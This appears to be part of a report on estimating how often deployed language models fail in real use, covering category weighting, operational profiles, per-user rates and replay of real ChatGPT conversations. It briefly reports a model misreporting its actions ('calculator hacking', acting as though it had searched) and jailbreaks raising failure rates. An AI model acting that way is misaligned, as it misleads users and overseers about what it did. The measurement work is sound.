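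A developer with only one product can draw test prompts in the same proportions as its traffic and use the plain average as its estimate, but a developer with many customers needs a separate rate for each category. Keeping a valid interval for each category widens the overall interval. In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, Hait (2026) calculates this effect for comparisons of two systems. With ten equally weighted and otherwise similar categories, adding up the separate intervals makes the overall interval at least 3.2 times as wide as pooling the data would.

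The weights are uncertain too. According to *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), almost everything known about ChatGPT use comes from its operator's aggregate reports. The study collected conversations from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, but by its own account, its estimates describe those participants and not the four countries' populations.

### When test prompts and real ones differ

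Reweighting assumes that the prompts in a category fail as often in the test as they do in use. If the real failure rates are $p'_c$, the estimate is wrong by

$$\sum_c w_c\,(p_c - p'_c)$$

even if the weights are perfect. Designers tend to pick difficult prompts, which makes the estimate too high. But they can also miss the kinds of request on which the model does fail, which makes it too low.

OpenAI's Challenging Prompts tests consist of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5.4's results on these tests with its failure rates in ChatGPT.

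| Category | Failure rate in the test | Failures per 100,000 replies in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |

In the test, the model did worse on graphic violence than on sexual content, but in ChatGPT it produced disallowed sexual content eight times as often. Different weights could explain this, since requests for sexual content may be much more common. But weights alone can't explain the last row, because even if the 0.0% was rounded down from just under 0.05%, more than a fifth of all messages to ChatGPT would have to be requests for help with non-violent wrongdoing. The real requests must include some that the model handles worse than the ones in the test.

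The test can also show a change in the wrong direction. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate for violent wrongdoing rose from 2.1% to 2.9% in the test but fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 replies in ChatGPT.

### Operational profiles

Reliability engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. They describe the demands users place on a system with an operational profile, which is a probability distribution over the system's inputs. They define reliability as the probability that the system runs without failure for a given period in a given environment, so the same software can be reliable for one customer and unreliable for another.

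Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, apply this idea in a method called HIP-LLM. Like HiBayES, it partially pools the results for related kinds of task. It then weights them by an explicit operational profile, and it repeats the calculation with a range of priors, so the answer is a range as well. For $n$ future tasks, the probability of no failures is

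$$R(n) = \Big(\sum_c w_c\,(1-p_c)\Big)^n$$

In one experiment, GPT-4o answered 90.9% of a set of yes/no reading questions correctly but only 55.2% of a set of multiple-choice ones. If nine tenths of a user's tasks are like the yes/no questions and the rest are like the multiple-choice ones, GPT-4o's weighted accuracy is 87%. If the proportions are reversed, it is 59%, and the chance of ten correct answers in a row falls from 26% to 0.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the two sets, so the same change in the mix of tasks lowers its accuracy only from 89% to 85%. A buyer who doesn't know the mix has good reason to prefer the model whose accuracy varies less between types of task.

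These are capability tests, and the profiles are invented or based on the sizes of the datasets, so the experiment illustrates the method but provides little evidence about any real product. The formula also assumes that each task is drawn independently from the overall mix, whereas real users tend to specialise. Suppose 90% of GPT-4o's users ask only yes/no questions and the other 10% ask only multiple-choice ones. The average chance of ten correct answers in a row is then 35%, not the 26% the formula gives, but it is 0.3% for users in the smaller group.

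### From a benchmark score to a legal bill

Yu and colleagues recommend multiplying a benchmark's failure rate by how common such requests are in use. They took refusal rates from AIR-Bench 2024 and the frequency of each kind of request from WildChat, the public collection of real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of prompts about sexual content and 84.8% of those about violence and extremism, which looks like a small difference. But sexual content made up 5.9% of WildChat queries and violence 0.8%, so the estimates are about 1,150 and 120 failures per 100,000 queries. (These figures come from the paper's appendix, because a table in the main text mixes up the two categories.)

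This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that a model fails as often on real prompts as on test prompts. The estimate for sexual content is about ten times the rate that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4. The models, users and definitions of failure all differ, so the comparison doesn't refute the estimate, but the estimate shouldn't be treated as a measured rate.

Yu and colleagues also convert a failure rate into a sum of money. Their example is a platform with 1,000 daily users who each send about ten queries a day, or 3.65 million queries a year.

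1. About 1% of WildChat queries contain known jailbreak patterns, which would be 36,500 queries a year on this platform.
2. GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of HarmBench's copyright items when researchers added jailbreaks, which gives 219 failures.
3. About 0.2% of alleged infringements lead to a lawsuit, judging by the ratio of US copyright cases to takedown notices. That is 0.44 cases a year.
4. At $31,591 per case, the expected cost is about $14,000 a year, which the paper rounds to $10,000.

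The paper presents this only as an order-of-magnitude illustration, and acknowledges that it treats every jailbreak as a request for copyrighted text because no better figure exists. The last step also uses the wrong kind of average. The $31,591 comes from averaging the logarithms of past awards, which gives a typical award. An expected cost requires the ordinary average, which a few huge awards can raise a great deal. If awards follow a log-normal distribution with the spread the paper reports, the ordinary average is about $400,000 and the expected cost is closer to $180,000 a year.

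Yu and colleagues estimate the potential harm from chatbots' answers to American teenagers about suicide attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time, but the estimated total harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the study assumes that far more teenagers use ChatGPT than Claude. A public health official deciding where to act first should care about the total, but it doesn't help a parent decide which chatbot is safer for one child.

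### Rates per message and per user

Suppose 0.01% of a model's replies are unsafe and each user sends 100 messages a week. That is an average of 0.01 unsafe replies per user. The share of users who get at least one is

$$\text{share of users affected} = \frac{\text{failure rate per message} \times \text{messages per user}}{\text{failures per affected user}}$$

If failures are independent and equally likely for everyone, about 1% of users are affected each week, and almost all of them get exactly one failure. If each affected user gets 20 failures instead, only 0.05% of users are affected.

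Real figures for both units are rare, but OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These rates describe what users write, not how often the model responds badly, so they estimate $w_c$ rather than $p_c$.

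Signs of psychosis or mania are clearly concentrated among certain users. If they were scattered randomly across messages, and each user sent 70 messages a week, the rate Yu and colleagues assume for daily users, they would appear in the messages of 0.7% of users. That is ten times OpenAI's figure, so each affected user would actually have about ten such messages a week on average. If users averaged 20 messages a week, the number would be about three. Both estimates are rough because OpenAI rounds the 0.01% figure to one digit.

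The statement also gives figures for suicide, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, but these don't belong in the formula because the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

Detection errors matter a lot at rates this low. If one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags one in 10,000 of the others, more than half of the flagged messages are false alarms. A detector that reads one message at a time can also miss people whose signs are spread over an otherwise ordinary conversation, so OpenAI now has ChatGPT look for some risks across messages.

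*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used the conversation as its unit, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might lead users to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about one in 300 showed that the user was severely vulnerable. At 100 million conversations a day, those rates would mean roughly 76,000 and 300,000 conversations. For privacy reasons the researchers rated each transcript on its own, so the results don't show whether 76,000 conversations would involve 76,000 people or a much smaller group having repeated conversations.

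### Replaying real conversations

Developers can avoid estimating category weights by testing a new model on real traffic. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed the last reply, and had the new model write a replacement. A grader then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The full study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

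When the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for Challenging Prompts. But for GPT-5.4 it was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and acts as though it has searched for something. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2.

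A change in what users asked for could have caused such an error, so the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, which means they came from differences between the test software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. ChatGPT's mix of requests therefore seems stable enough between releases for old conversations to be useful, but it isn't constant. Within a single model's deployment, a typical misbehavior rate varied more over the weeks than it changed between successive models, though updates to the system prompt may explain part of that variation.

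Outside evaluators can't repeat this test because, as OpenAI acknowledges, developers usually can't share private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the method correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time. WildChat is a weak substitute, but it lets outsiders compare developers on the same real conversations.

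### Past users and future attackers

Logs cover only people who have used a product, and usually not all of them. The ChatGPT sample left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, users who had opted out, and everyone who reaches the models through other companies' software. A hospital that builds its own assistant on GPT-5.4 can't assume any of the rates above apply to its patients.

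Attackers are a harder problem because they adopt methods that work. Suppose one message in 100,000 is an attack of a certain kind, and 30% of these attacks succeed. They add 0.3 failures per 100,000 messages, which a developer might reasonably ignore. If somebody publishes the method and its share of traffic rises to 1%, the attacks add 300 failures per 100,000 messages, even though the model hasn't changed. Adversarial tests are therefore still necessary, and their results should be kept separate from the estimate for ordinary use.

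Very rare failures can also escape notice. With about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues could expect to detect a new kind of misbehavior only if it occurred in at least 0.003% of replies. If each user sends 100 messages a week, a failure just below that threshold could still reach almost 0.3% of users every week, so developers also need to keep looking for failures after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find unknown failures from users' reactions.

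A low average can also hide a high risk for one group. If 1% of users face a failure rate of 1% per message and everyone else faces none, the overall rate is 0.01%, as in the earlier example. But 63% of the users in that group will get at least one unsafe reply within 100 messages. In the Claude conversations, the potential for harm was also concentrated, though less sharply, in subjects such as relationships and health, while software work, about 40% of use, had very little. If software work had none, the rate in the remaining conversations would be about two thirds higher than the average.

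### One user's next message

An evaluation on production traffic supports a claim about a message drawn at random from that traffic. GPT-5.4's reply to such a message had about a 0.11% chance of containing disallowed sexual content. The chance may be different for the next message from a randomly chosen user, because heavy users send more of the messages. Suppose a tenth of users send 200 messages a week and 0.02% of the replies they receive are failures, while the rest send ten messages a week and 0.001% of the replies they receive are failures. The failure rate is then 0.014% for a random message but 0.003% for a random user's next message.

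For a particular user, the most relevant figure is the failure rate on similar messages sent in the same product after a similar conversation. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe faces far less risk than the average, while someone in the middle of a psychotic episode may face far more. But narrowing the group quickly reduces the available data. If 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis, a random sample of 700,000 replies includes only about 70 replies to such messages. Even if all 70 were safe, the evaluator could rule out only failure rates above about 4% for messages of that kind.
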